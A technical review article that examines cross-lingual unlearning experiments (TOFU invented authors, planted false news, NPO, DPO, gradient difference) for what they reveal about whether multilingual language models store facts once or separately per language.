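# What cross-lingual unlearning experiments show about how language models store facts

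## What the experiments test, and what each view of storage predicts

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large amount of text, to predict which word or piece of a word comes next. Developers call this first stage pretraining, and they often follow it with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A multilingual model is trained on text in many languages and uses one set of numerical weights for all of them. Developers don't assign separate parts of the network to Turkish and English, so if such a division exists, it developed during training, and finding it takes experiments.

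Multilingual language models carry some of what they learn in one language over to others, even when they aren't trained to do so. So when a developer trains a model to forget a fact using only English examples, it is hard to predict whether the model will still give that fact in Turkish, though it often does. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes this uncertainty to the weights that the languages share.

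People want facts removed from language models mostly for legal or protective reasons. European and Californian privacy laws give people a right to have their data deleted, and *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and does not want a chatbot answering questions about them. Copyright holders have a similar complaint about books. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed removing knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks before a provider deploys a model, so that a user who gets past the model's refusals still can't obtain that knowledge. In all these cases the removal needs to work in every language, because removing a person's address in English does little for them if the model still gives it out in Hindi.

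Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The items it should lose are the forget set, and the items it should keep are the retain set. The cleaner method is to train the model again from the beginning without the forget set, which produces a retain-only model, but this is usually far too expensive. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the retain-only model to define the goal of unlearning, which is for a model trained on all the data to behave like one trained only on the retain set.

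With several languages, the ideal result of unlearning has to be defined carefully. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, distinguish forgetting that should reach every language from forgetting that should stay inside one, and they test both in ten languages. They trained a retain-only model for the first goal but not for the second, because a model that keeps the facts in nine languages may transfer them to the tenth.

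### A test bed of invented authors

Most of the experiments build on TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 authors who do not exist. One pair, for example, gives historical fiction as the genre in which Carmen Montenegro mainly writes. In a first attempt, GPT-4 had produced authors mostly born in the 1970s, with book titles full of "echoes" and "whispers", and a model could have guessed such details without being trained on them. The researchers therefore specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance.

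TOFU uses invented facts so that researchers can control where a model learns them. A real fact may appear in hundreds of training documents in a dozen languages, and nobody can reconstruct which of them the model learned it from, whereas a TOFU fact comes only from the fine-tuning set. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 invented authors, train it to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compare the result with a retain-only model, which here requires only a second round of fine-tuning on the remaining authors.

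That comparison matters more than it may seem. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B already scored 0.36 out of 1 on a measure of word overlap with the right TOFU answers, presumably because the answers repeat so much of the question. Fine-tuning raised the score to 0.98. A model that had truly lost the facts should therefore fall back to somewhere near 0.36, and a score of zero would be a sign of damage. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, build this into a formula for residual access:

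$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

Here $p$ is the average probability that a model gives to the right answers: $p_{FT}$ for the fine-tuned model, $p_U$ for the same model after unlearning, and $p_O$ for the retain-only model. If the three values are 0.85, 0.25 and 0.05, then $R$ is 0.25, which means that a quarter of the access that fine-tuning gave remains. A negative $R$ means that the unlearned model gives the right answers a lower probability than the retain-only model does, so it also fails to match a model that never saw the data.

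The original TOFU score is instead the p-value of a statistical test. For each question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right one. They then test whether these ratios have the same distribution in the unlearned and retain-only models. A high p-value counts as good forgetting, but it means only that the test detected no difference between the two models. It doesn't measure how much knowledge remains. Some of the cross-lingual studies report this score and others report probabilities, so their results are hard to compare.

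TOFU's control also has a drawback, because a model trained on five passes through a few thousand question-answer pairs may not store them the way it stores facts it learned from scattered web pages. Lizzo and Heck (2026) raise this concern about their own results in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*.

### Four choices of language

To extend TOFU beyond English, researchers need parallel data, meaning the same questions and answers in several languages. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. Farashah and colleagues cover ten languages, and Skow and colleagues cover 174 combinations of language and script. Translation errors could be mistaken for differences in forgetting, so Lizzo and Heck had bilingual reviewers check 400 items in each of their six translated versions.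 Between 93 and 99 percent passed.

Every cross-lingual experiment involves four choices of language, even if it doesn't vary them all. The teaching language is the one in which the model learned the fact, and the unlearning language is the one used in the examples meant to remove it. The query language is the language of the test question. The answer language is the one in which the model replies, or in which the researchers score the reply. Xiang and colleagues vary the first three across their five languages, which gives 125 combinations for one model. Farashah and colleagues teach the facts in all ten languages at once and vary only the unlearning and query languages. These two designs test different things, and much apparent disagreement in the literature comes from treating them as the same test. Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, call the field fragmented and plan a common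 benchmark.

The answer language is the easiest of the four to overlook. Skow and colleagues measure how much probability the model gives to a fixed right answer in a chosen language. Xiang and colleagues let the model write its own answer and have a second model judge whether it means the same as the right one. If a model answers a Turkish question correctly but in English, a slip known as language confusion, the second method can count the answer as a leak, while the first may not detect it if it scores only the Turkish sentence. The two methods can also give different results within a single language, since a model may write "I don't know" and still give the right answer a much higher probability than a wrong one.

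The wording of the questions and the length of the unlearning run also affect the result. Shao and colleagues word each question in four ways because they consider failure on one wording "weak evidence of forgetting". If unlearning in English runs long enough, the model will also fail in Turkish, and at much else. Skow and colleagues therefore stop each run as soon as 95 percent of the access in the unlearning language is gone, and only then test the other languages.

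### What the training objectives act on

Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to the right answer $y$ to question $x$, and $p_0$ for the same quantity before unlearning began. $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the forget and retain sets. Ordinary training raises the probability of right answers. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set, by minimizing

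$$\mathbb{E}_F[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

The trouble is that this quantity has no floor. Zhang and colleagues show that an example the model has already lost goes on pushing the weights as hard as before, so that the model soon writes gibberish. In Lizzo and Heck's English comparison, gradient ascent brought general usefulness down to zero in all three models they tried. Gradient difference adds a counterweight, ordinary training on the retain set:

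$$\mathbb{E}_F[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_R[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, puts in the missing floor:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio $p_\theta/p_0$. At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1. As the answer becomes unlikely, both shrink towards zero, and training stops lowering the answer's probability. The constant $\beta$ sets how soon that happens, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent.

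Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer one reply to another. Xiang and colleagues use it as their main method, with a refusal such as "I don't know" as the preferred reply $y^+$ and the true answer as the rejected one $y$. It minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

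where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output alone and works on the activations $h$, the numbers that pass between layers inside the network. It goes back to Li and colleagues, who at first steered the activations along the difference between a prompt casting the model as a novice and one casting it as an expert. In the form that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets out, the target is a fixed random direction $u$ scaled by a constant $c$, and a second term, with weight $\alpha$, holds the retain set in place:

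$$\mathbb{E}_F\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2.$$

None of these formulas contains a term for the fact itself. When the unlearning language is English, $x$ is an English question and $y$ an English sentence, and any weight change that makes the sentence unlikely after the question lowers the loss. Training could do this by destroying the model's record of Carmen Montenegro's genre, or by teaching the model to decline English questions that contain that name. RMU acts earlier in the network, but it also uses only English inputs, and nothing in it requires a Turkish question to produce the same scrambled state.

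Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, favor a different kind of method, called UNLEARN. It trains a small set of weight directions on the facts the model should forget, separates them from the directions that other tasks need, and removes them from the model. This comes closer to targeting a record, though the method still has to find the directions from examples in some language.

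### Three views of storage

Shared storage is the view that one internal record of a fact serves all languages. Lizzo and Heck reason that if the weights that carry a fact in different languages overlap, forgetting it in one language may transfer to the others.

The opposite view is that a model stores a separate copy of a fact for each language. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) raises the possibility that models "merely encode isolated linguistic silos", and *Skill Issue* (2026) interprets earlier work as showing that even facts a model gives consistently in two languages are often "stored twice rather than shared". Consistency alone can't show which view is right, because a model trained on the same fact in French and Korean would give the same answer in both languages whether it stored the fact once or twice.

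In the third view, a shared fact with language-specific access, the model stores one record of the fact for all languages but uses different steps in each language to process a question and produce an answer. The table shows what each view predicts when the unlearning is done in English, first for a fact taught only in Turkish and then for one taught in every language.

| View | Taught in Turkish, removed in English | Taught in all languages, removed in English |
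|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | English questions work before removal. Afterwards the fact is gone in Turkish and everywhere else. | The fact goes in every language, to about the same degree. |
| Separate copies | English questions fail from the start, so removal finds nothing to act on. Turkish answers survive. | English answers go. All the others survive. |
| Shared fact, language-specific access | English questions may fail from the start although the record exists. Turkish answers fall if removal reaches the record or a step that Turkish also uses. Otherwise they survive. | English answers go. The others fall to the extent that they share steps with English. |

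Shared storage alone has trouble explaining why models, even before unlearning, do much worse in languages other than the one in which they were taught the facts. To explain this, its defenders have to add a claim about access, which turns it into the third view. The third view is compatible with nearly any result in the table, so a result that merely fits it is weak evidence for it. Stronger evidence requires correctly predicting which step the unlearning will change.

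Mixtures are also possible. A model might keep one record for a fact that appeared in its training data in a single language and several for a fact that appeared in ten. Lizzo and Heck argue for a shared component with smaller language-specific parts.

### Why survival does not prove separate copies

Most discussion is about the right-hand column. For example, developers remove a fact in English, but the model still gives it when someone asks in Hindi. This result matches the predictions in two of the three rows, so it doesn't by itself show that the model had a separate copy of the fact for Hindi.

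Answering a question takes at least three steps. The model has to work out which author and which attribute the question is about, retrieve the fact, and put it into words in some language. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) and *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) report signs of roughly this sequence in several models, with the middle step largely shared across languages and the wording specific to each.

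Unlearning in English could break the reading step, so that the English question no longer leads to the record but the Hindi question still does. It could also break the wording step, so that the model retrieves "historical fiction" as before but then writes "I don't know". Hindi answers would survive in both cases, even though there was only ever one record. Every language should lose the fact together only if unlearning damages retrieval or the record itself. A change that stops a model from stating a fact while the fact remains in its weights is called suppression. Training towards "I don't know" seems very likely to produce suppression, since it rewards only a change in wording.

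Lizzo and Heck give the same caution in terms of privacy. They call the different ways of retrieving a piece of information access paths, and argue that successful unlearning on one path cannot show that the information is unreachable through the others. Nor does a model's failure to answer on every path prove that the fact was stored in a single record. TOFU's questions normally contain the author's full name, which is the same or nearly the same in English, German and Turkish. A model that had learned to decline whenever that name appeared would fail in all three languages, however many copies of the fact remained intact.

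### Observations that would separate the views

The left-hand column is more informative than the right, because there the views disagree about Turkish. Xiang and colleagues tested this case with Qwen2.5-7B. Their Turkish-taught model got only 11 percent on English questions about the forget set, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score by 55 points, while its scores on the authors it was meant to remember changed very little. A strict version of the separate-copies view cannot explain this, because the model had almost no English copy to remove, and removing it should not have affected the Turkish one. The result does not show which of the other two views is right, or whether unlearning damaged the Turkish record itself or only the model's access to it.

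Asking a question in one language and requesting the answer in another helps distinguish a failure to retrieve a fact from a failure to express it. If a model fails to answer an English question in English but answers it correctly in Turkish, it understood the question and retrieved the fact, so the problem was in producing the English answer. If each language had its own copy of the fact, we would expect the model to fail both times, unless English questions could also retrieve the Turkish copy. In that case, the copies would no longer be separate in any useful sense.

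Another control keeps the language fixed and changes only the script or the phrasing. Nobody supposes that a model stores separate copies of a fact for Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Roman letters, or for each paraphrase. Skow and colleagues report that forgetting fails to carry over even between these versions. If so, its failure to carry over from English to Hindi is poor evidence that the model stores a separate copy for each language.

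The remaining tests intervene inside the network. One removes the weights that several languages share and, separately, those that only one language uses, to see which languages lose the fact in each case. Another tries to restore the fact with an intervention that carries no information about it. If the model answers correctly again, the fact was still stored, and unlearning had changed only the model's access to it.

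## Facts taught in one language and removed in another

Suppose a model has learned about an invented author only from Turkish text. If it can then answer English questions about her, it must be using something it learned from that text, because there was no English version to memorize. Real training data often contains the same fact in many languages, which is the most obvious reason to expect separate copies, but that reason doesn't apply here. Separate copies are still possible, because training on Turkish text might store a fact in several parts of the network, and English questions might activate some of those parts more easily than others.

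The design also resembles a failure that could easily happen. A developer who filters English text well but Hausa text badly may end up with a model that learned something harmful only from Hausa text, and will probably try to remove it in English.

### False news stories in nine languages

In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) imitated this situation by planting a falsehood in each of 100 real news stories. One story reports that the Museum of Modern Art in New York has opened an exhibition on art and artificial intelligence. The false version adds a leaked report that some of the artworks contain hidden symbols meant to manipulate visitors. GPT-4o expanded each real story into 100 articles and each false one into 20, and a translation model translated the false articles into German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian. The researchers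 then trained nine versions of Llama 3 8B, each on the same 10,000 real articles in English plus the 2,000 false articles in either English or one of the eight other languages. The conference version, *Learn and Unlearn* (Lu and Koehn, 2025), reaches the same conclusions.

All nine models learned about the exhibition from 100 English articles, and only the detail about hidden symbols was confined to the teaching language. An English question about the symbols therefore concerned a story that the model had already learned in English. In experiments with invented authors, by contrast, a model taught in Turkish was taught nothing about the author in any other language. This may be why the false news spread further across languages than the invented biographies described below.

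To measure the spread, Lu and Koehn wrote 100 questions about the falsehoods and had them translated into all nine languages. GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained the planted detail. The questions are rather leading. One asks what "controversial discovery" someone made about the artworks, which presupposes that there was one. But a model trained only on the real articles gave almost no false answers, so the wording can't account for the false answers from models trained on the falsehoods.

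The models gave at least 60 false answers out of 100 when questioned in the language in which they had been taught the falsehoods. The count often exceeded 40 when they were taught in one high-resource language (one with plenty of training text) and questioned in another. It was typically above 20 when either language was low-resource. Falsehoods taught in English spread the most to other languages.

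Lu and Koehn write that falsehoods from every teaching language produced at least 20 false answers to English questions. They also report that falsehoods taught in Hausa appeared in 82 answers to Hausa questions and in at most 11 answers in any other language. These statements contradict each other unless the second figure leaves out English. If 11 is right, the Hausa result before any unlearning is close to what the separate-copies view predicts, and the claim that false information spreads from every language is too strong. The spread among English, German, French, Chinese and Russian doesn't depend on this figure.

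### What four forget sets removed

Lu and Koehn used gradient difference for the unlearning. They had GPT-4o write new articles about the same stories, so the model had to forget the content of the falsehoods and not just the sentences it had trained on. They stopped a run if the quality of the model's answers about real news dropped by more than 20 percent.

When the false articles were in English, an English forget set removed 94 percent of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. The results varied much more when the articles were in another language. The table shows the change in the number of false answers for models taught in languages other than English. Its last two columns exclude English and the teaching language.

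| Language of the forget set | Questions in English | Questions in the teaching language | Questions in other high-resource languages | Questions in other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55%, then no further fall | −63% | A smaller fall, and sometimes a rise |
| Teaching language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages | +30% | – | +25% | +117% |
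| Half English, half teaching language | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

With an English forget set, false answers in the teaching language fell by 55 percent early in training and then stopped falling. We would expect a partial fall if the two languages share some of the steps that lead to the fact, but not if the fact is in shared storage or in strictly separate copies. A model with overlapping copies could also produce this result.

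The row for the teaching language contains the reverse case, and I think it is the more surprising of the two.

 

These models were not trained on the falsehoods in English, so their false English answers must come from the articles in the teaching language. Unlearning in the teaching language removed 97 percent of the false answers in that language but left the English ones in place. If the model had a single record and unlearning had erased it, the English answers would have disappeared too. Either the record survived and unlearning only stopped the model from retrieving it when questioned in the teaching language, or training had already produced something the model could use independently to answer English questions.

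The 11 percent rise is small. A model that gave 30 false answers to English questions before unlearning would give about 33 afterwards. The important result is that the number of false English answers didn't fall.

The retain set may explain part of the pattern, because it stayed in English while the researchers translated the forget set. When everything to forget is in German and everything to keep is in English, training can lower its loss by making the model worse at German in general. Lu and Koehn repeated the procedure on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 and tested the model on school mathematics and science questions. Unlearning in the teaching language alone did the most damage, cutting accuracy from 0.77 to 0.30 in Chinese and from 0.30 to 0.07 in Hausa. Part of the 97 and 84 percent falls in the table may therefore reflect lost ability in those languages. Accuracy in English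 also fell, from 0.92 to 0.67, so general damage can't explain why the false English answers survived.

Shao and colleagues found a similar imbalance with NPO in a test where the model was supposed to forget facts in only one language. When that language was Arabic, the model scored 0.596 in Arabic on the facts it should keep but averaged only 0.030 in the other languages, so protecting knowledge in one language evidently doesn't protect it in the rest.

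The mixed forget set avoids this problem. Half of its examples are in English, like the retain set, so language no longer separates what the model should forget from what it should keep, and training has to rely on content. Unlearning with this set removed nearly all false answers and barely changed accuracy, which ended at 0.92 in English, 0.75 in Chinese and 0.30 in Hausa. It also worked in languages that the set didn't contain. A falsehood taught in German and removed in German and English also disappeared from answers to Russian and Urdu questions. This is evidence against the model storing an independent copy of each fact in each language, since seven of the nine copies would have had no forget examples aimed at them. The result is consistent with either one record that the model accesses mainly through two languages or two records, one for English and one for the teaching language.

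Lu and Koehn explain the pattern by looking at which languages the models replied in before unlearning. When questions were in a high-resource language other than English or the teaching language, only 3 percent of replies about real news contained any of the teaching language, compared with 30 percent of replies about the falsehoods. The models also often answered questions in low-resource languages in the teaching language. The researchers conclude that models answer high-resource questions with knowledge that has already transferred across languages, while low-resource questions trigger knowledge still tied to the original text. This would explain why unlearning in English worked better for high-resource questions and unlearning in the teaching language worked better for low-resource ones.

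A developer has to know the teaching language to use the mixed forget set. Lu and Koehn suggest identifying it by perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model and has a minimum of 1. The false articles in Armenian had a perplexity of 3.43 for the original instruction-tuned model and 1.09 for the model trained on them. That training did not make German translations of the articles more predictable. So the model memorized the wording only in Armenian, even where prompts in other languages could retrieve the content.

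### Invented authors in five languages

Xiang and colleagues tested 125 combinations of teaching, unlearning and query language, using a forget set of two authors and 40 questions. They repeated the unlearning with five different choices of authors for Qwen2.5-7B, and ran a smaller set of combinations once for Gemma2-9B. Scores run from 0 to 100, and human annotators agreed with the judging model 89 percent of the time.

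Before unlearning, Qwen taught in English scored 93 on English questions about the forget set and 10 to 15 on questions in the other four languages. Results were similar for the other teaching languages, with scores of 82 to 99 in the teaching language and 4 to 16 in the others.

These low scores limit what most of the grid can show. In 100 of the 125 combinations, the query language differs from the teaching language and the starting score is 16 or less. On 40 questions, a score of 10 means about four right answers. For example, when the researchers taught the facts in English, then removed them and asked about them in German, the score fell by 4 points, with a margin of error of 6. The tables also don't include a retain-only model, so some of the right answers may have been guesses that no unlearning method should be expected to remove.

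The remaining 25 combinations are more informative because the query language matches the teaching language and the score starts high enough to fall. The next table shows how many points Qwen gained or lost in each.

| Teaching and query language | Score before | Removed in English | Removed in Chinese | Removed in German | Removed in Russian | Removed in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
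| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

A strict separate-copies view can't explain the 55-point fall in the Turkish row, because the model had almost no English copy to remove. In both cases the model had scored 11 in the unlearning language before unlearning, but unlearning in German took only 17 points off facts taught in English.

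The rival explanation is that the model learned to decline whenever it met the two authors' names, which look much the same in English and Turkish. The Qwen results partly fit this, since English unlearning had large effects on German and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet, a small effect on Russian and none on Chinese. But similar spelling can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect both directions equally, and the transfer was uneven. Unlearning in English lowered the German score by 41 points, while unlearning in Turkish lowered it by only 8.

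Gemma provides better evidence against the spelling explanation. English unlearning removed 83 of the 91 points it scored in Turkish, 60 of 90 in Russian and 42 of 91 in Chinese. Russian and Chinese texts normally write foreign names in their own scripts, so a habit of declining to answer would have to depend on something more abstract than the letters, such as the model's internal identification of the author. That would show that the model uses a shared step to read questions in different languages, but not that it has a shared record of the answer. These figures come from a single run on 40 questions, but drops this large are hard to attribute to chance.

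Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting transfers better between languages that share a script or a family, and from languages with more pretraining data. Lu and Koehn's results give some support to the first claim. They tried removing falsehoods in a language related to the one used to teach them. Unlearning in Dutch removed 27 false answers to German questions, but unlearning in Hindi removed only 3 to Urdu questions, even though Hindi and Urdu are very close when spoken and differ mainly in script. The second claim fits English better than Chinese. Qwen was trained on a great deal of Chinese, yet unlearning in Chinese never lowered the score in another language by more than 17 points. Lizzo and Heck likewise found stronger forgetting from English to other languages than in the opposite direction, so the advantage may be specific to English rather than common to all languages with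 a lot of pretraining data.

In the Qwen results, facts taught in Chinese give the strongest evidence that the model stores separate copies of a fact in different languages. Unlearning in the other four languages left the Chinese score unchanged or slightly higher. But Gemma's score fell 42 points when facts were taught in Chinese and unlearned in English, so teaching facts in Chinese does not protect them in every model.

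The grid also includes the reverse case, in which the researchers remove a fact in its teaching language and then ask for it in English. In Qwen, English scores started between 8 and 16 and fell by only 2 to 6 points, whereas unlearning in English brought them down to between 1 and 3. This agrees with the news experiment, where English answers also survived, but the scores are too low to be strong evidence. In Gemma, the effect on English varied between languages, even with the same unlearning method. Unlearning in Russian lowered the English score for Russian-taught facts from 24 to 19, while unlearning in German lowered the English score for German-taught facts from 53 to 5.

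### Answering in the teaching language

Before any unlearning, Xiang and colleagues tested whether the model was failing to retrieve facts or failing to word the answers. They asked questions in one language and told the model to answer only in the language it was taught the facts in, for all 20 pairs of different languages.

Every language pair improved when the answer was in the language the fact was taught in. The largest gain was for German questions about facts taught in English, where switching the answer from German to English added 61 points. Chinese, Russian and Turkish questions about the same facts gained between 27 and 30. English questions about facts taught in Turkish gained 33, which suggests the model had been retrieving those facts more often than its English answers indicated. This helps explain how unlearning in English could affect Turkish.

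These gains are hard to explain if the model stores a separate copy of each fact for each language, since a model that answers a German question correctly in English must be using what it learned in English. Xiang and colleagues infer that the languages share an internal space of concepts and that the gaps between languages arise mainly when the model puts an answer into words.

The scores are better evidence for the first part of this inference than for the second. If both sets of scores come from the same questions, the 61-point gain raises the score on German questions from 11 to 72, which closes about three quarters of the gap to the English score of 93. For each of the other 19 pairs, the gain closes less than half of the gap. For example, the score on English questions about Chinese-taught facts rises from 8 to 19, while Chinese questions score 82. So in most pairs, something besides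 wording still keeps the model from giving the right answer. The model may fail to connect the question with the record, or it may ignore the instruction and answer in the wrong language.

For each pair, the researchers also compared the gain from answering in the teaching language with the points that the teaching language lost when unlearning used the question's language. The correlation was 0.50, so the gains account for about a quarter of the variation in how much forgetting transferred. A positive correlation is expected if the languages share the stored fact, because a language whose questions reach the fact more reliably should also let unlearning reach it more reliably.

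German questions about English-taught facts are the main exception. They show by far the largest gain, yet unlearning in German lowered the English score by only 17 points. Without this pair, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.66. The model clearly used the English-taught facts to answer German questions, so if unlearning in German had erased those facts, its English answers should have become much worse. It seems more likely that unlearning mostly changed the language-specific step of responding in German. The researchers also found that most of the change inside the network was in the layers that prepare the output, as a later section describes.

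### Whether unlearning pushes facts into other languages

In one part of the news experiment, Lu and Koehn translated the forget set into twenty languages that had not been teaching languages, including Spanish, Japanese, Hindi and Lingala, and used these translations for unlearning. False answers fell in the three of these languages that they checked, but rose in the nine original languages, by 30 percent in English and by 117 percent in low-resource languages. The researchers conclude that unlearning "pushes fake information into other languages rather than completely removing it".

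Nothing in the training objective would move facts between languages in this way. The forget term only lowers the probability of the false articles, and the retain term only raises the probability of the real ones. If facts could move like this, all three views of storage would need revising, but false answers can become more frequent for more ordinary reasons.

One possible explanation is that unlearning in twenty languages made the models more likely to reply in English or in the teaching language, where the falsehoods were easier to express. The models often replied in a language other than that of the question, and GPT-4 checked each answer for the planted detail. In the experiment with invented authors, asking for answers in a different language raised scores by up to 61 points without any change to the weights. Lu and Koehn counted reply languages before unlearning, and repeating the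 count afterwards would test this explanation.

The retain set could also have contributed. It contains real English articles about the same 100 stories, and training on them may have refreshed the model's memory of those stories, including the false details. The forget term would directly oppose this effect if the forget set were in English, but might not if it were in Lingala or Hindi.

Gradient ascent is another possible cause, because it disturbs so much of the network that it could plausibly raise some scores while lowering others. Xiang and colleagues tested it alongside NPO and their main method, DPO, in tables whose starting scores match Gemma's. Averaged over the 20 pairs in which the unlearning and teaching languages differ, gradient ascent lowered the score in the teaching language by 57 points, compared with 29 for DPO and 27 for NPO. Shao and colleagues found that gradient ascent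 in English or Japanese reduced access to nearly zero in every language they tested, and they describe such strong forgetting as broad damage to the model's knowledge.

Unlearning facts in one language sometimes raised scores in others. When Xiang and colleagues taught facts in Turkish and removed them in Turkish by gradient ascent, the Turkish score fell by 69 points, while the Russian score rose by 29 and the Chinese score by 24. A similar rise occurred when no language had lost the facts. With facts taught in Turkish and DPO unlearning in Russian, the German score rose by 30 points, while the Turkish score fell by only 4 and the Russian score rose by 2. The German gain therefore can't have come from facts displaced from another language, although the first result alone would suggest displacement. Further training seems to make a model give answers it already half knows more or less readily.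 These are single runs, and 30 points is about 12 questions.

A control experiment could test the claim that unlearning pushes facts across languages against these other explanations. Researchers would repeat the unlearning in the same twenty languages, with the same retain set, but fill the forget set with articles unrelated to the planted falsehoods. If false answers in English and Hausa rose just as much, the rise would be a side effect of the extra training. If they rose only when the forget set contained the falsehoods, the claim would deserve more serious attention.

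## Facts taught in every language and removed in one

Many researchers use parallel data to teach a model each fact in all the test languages at once, then remove it in one. Every language starts with a high score, so a fall can show up in any of them, which was not true of most pairs in the single-language experiments. But the researchers put every version into the training set themselves, so if the model has separate copies of a fact, that may only be because of how it was trained. For example, a model that has read the same detail about an author several times each in English, Hindi and Korean may have memorized three sentences.

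If a fact taught in every language is removed in English but survives in Hindi, that is limited evidence about ordinary pretraining. A famous fact may well appear in a dozen languages on the web, but rarely as matching translations that the model sees equally often, and a private person's details may appear in only one or two languages.

Teaching a fact in every language could also make forgetting more local without creating separate copies of the fact. Ten versions give the model practice at reading the question and wording the answer in ten languages. Even if the model stores the fact only once, damaging the steps it uses in English could leave it able to recall the fact in the other nine. Forgetting that spreads across languages is more informative than forgetting that stays in one, because it could not happen if the copies were strictly separate.

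### Ten languages and three methods

Farashah and colleagues fine-tuned Aya-Expanse 8B, an open multilingual model, on all 200 TOFU authors in English, French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. They then removed two authors in one language at a time, using gradient difference, NPO and a variant called GradDiff-KL, which penalizes the model when its predictions drift from the original model's. They tested each of the 30 resulting models in all ten languages, measuring the probability of the right answer, adjusted for its length.

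They describe the effects as "predominantly language-specific, with only limited cross-lingual transfer", but some results in their heatmaps don't fit this description well. With GradDiff-KL, unlearning in English reduced the probability in Russian to 0.38 of its earlier value, and unlearning in Russian reduced the probability in English to 0.20 of its earlier value.

Even these fractions overstate what survived, because they don't subtract the retain-only model's probability, which was between 0.08 and 0.13 in nine of the languages and 0.31 in Hindi. After GradDiff-KL unlearning in Russian, for example, the probability in Hindi was 0.49 of its earlier value, but residual access was only 0.25. The next table gives residual access calculated from the published probabilities.

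| Method | In the unlearning language | Average in the other nine | Russian, after removal in English | English, after removal in Russian | English, after removal in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | −0.14 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| GradDiff-KL | −0.15 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The summary holds for NPO but not for GradDiff-KL, which removed an average of 61 percent of the access in languages it never trained on. The methods differ in the overall level of their heatmaps, which correlation doesn't measure. Farashah and colleagues call the transfer largely independent of the method because the three heatmaps correlate at 0.77 to 0.92, but those correlations reflect only similar patterns of high and low cells.

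Some of that difference probably comes from how much each run removed in the unlearning language. Both versions of gradient difference made the right answers less probable there than they are under the retain-only model, while NPO left about a fifth of the access in place. These figures don't show how much NPO's unlearning would have transferred to other languages if it had removed as much.

The differences between directions are also less reliable than they appear. The gap between 0.38 and 0.20 nearly disappears with the other two methods. Farashah and colleagues say that under GradDiff-KL, unlearning in Farsi strongly affected Arabic while unlearning in Arabic only marginally affected Farsi, but in their table the Farsi score falls from 0.91 to 0.41 after unlearning in Arabic.

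Another asymmetry appears in the answers to a question about a prize that one author won. After gradient difference in English, the model got the prize wrong in English but still named the Prix Goncourt in French. After gradient difference in French, it failed in both languages. Averaged over all the questions, however, unlearning in English had the larger effect on the other language. It lowered the French probability to 0.24, whereas French unlearning lowered the English probability only to 0.32.

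The Korean column is the most useful for the question of storage. GradDiff-KL with Korean examples lowered the English probability for the two authors from 0.98 to 0.12, close to the retain-only value of 0.09. If the model had stored a separate English copy of the facts, that copy should have survived. The English probability for the other authors fell only from 0.98 to 0.91, so this was not general damage to English. As with Gemma's Russian and Chinese results, the difference in script makes it unlikely that the model learned to react to the spelling of the names.

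Yet the same run left Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew with 60 to 67 percent of their access to the facts, so it did not erase one shared record that every language depends on. Korean seems to share something with English that it shares much less with Hindi. This could be part of the stored fact or some of the steps that lead to it. The forget set had only 40 questions, and the tables give no margins of error.

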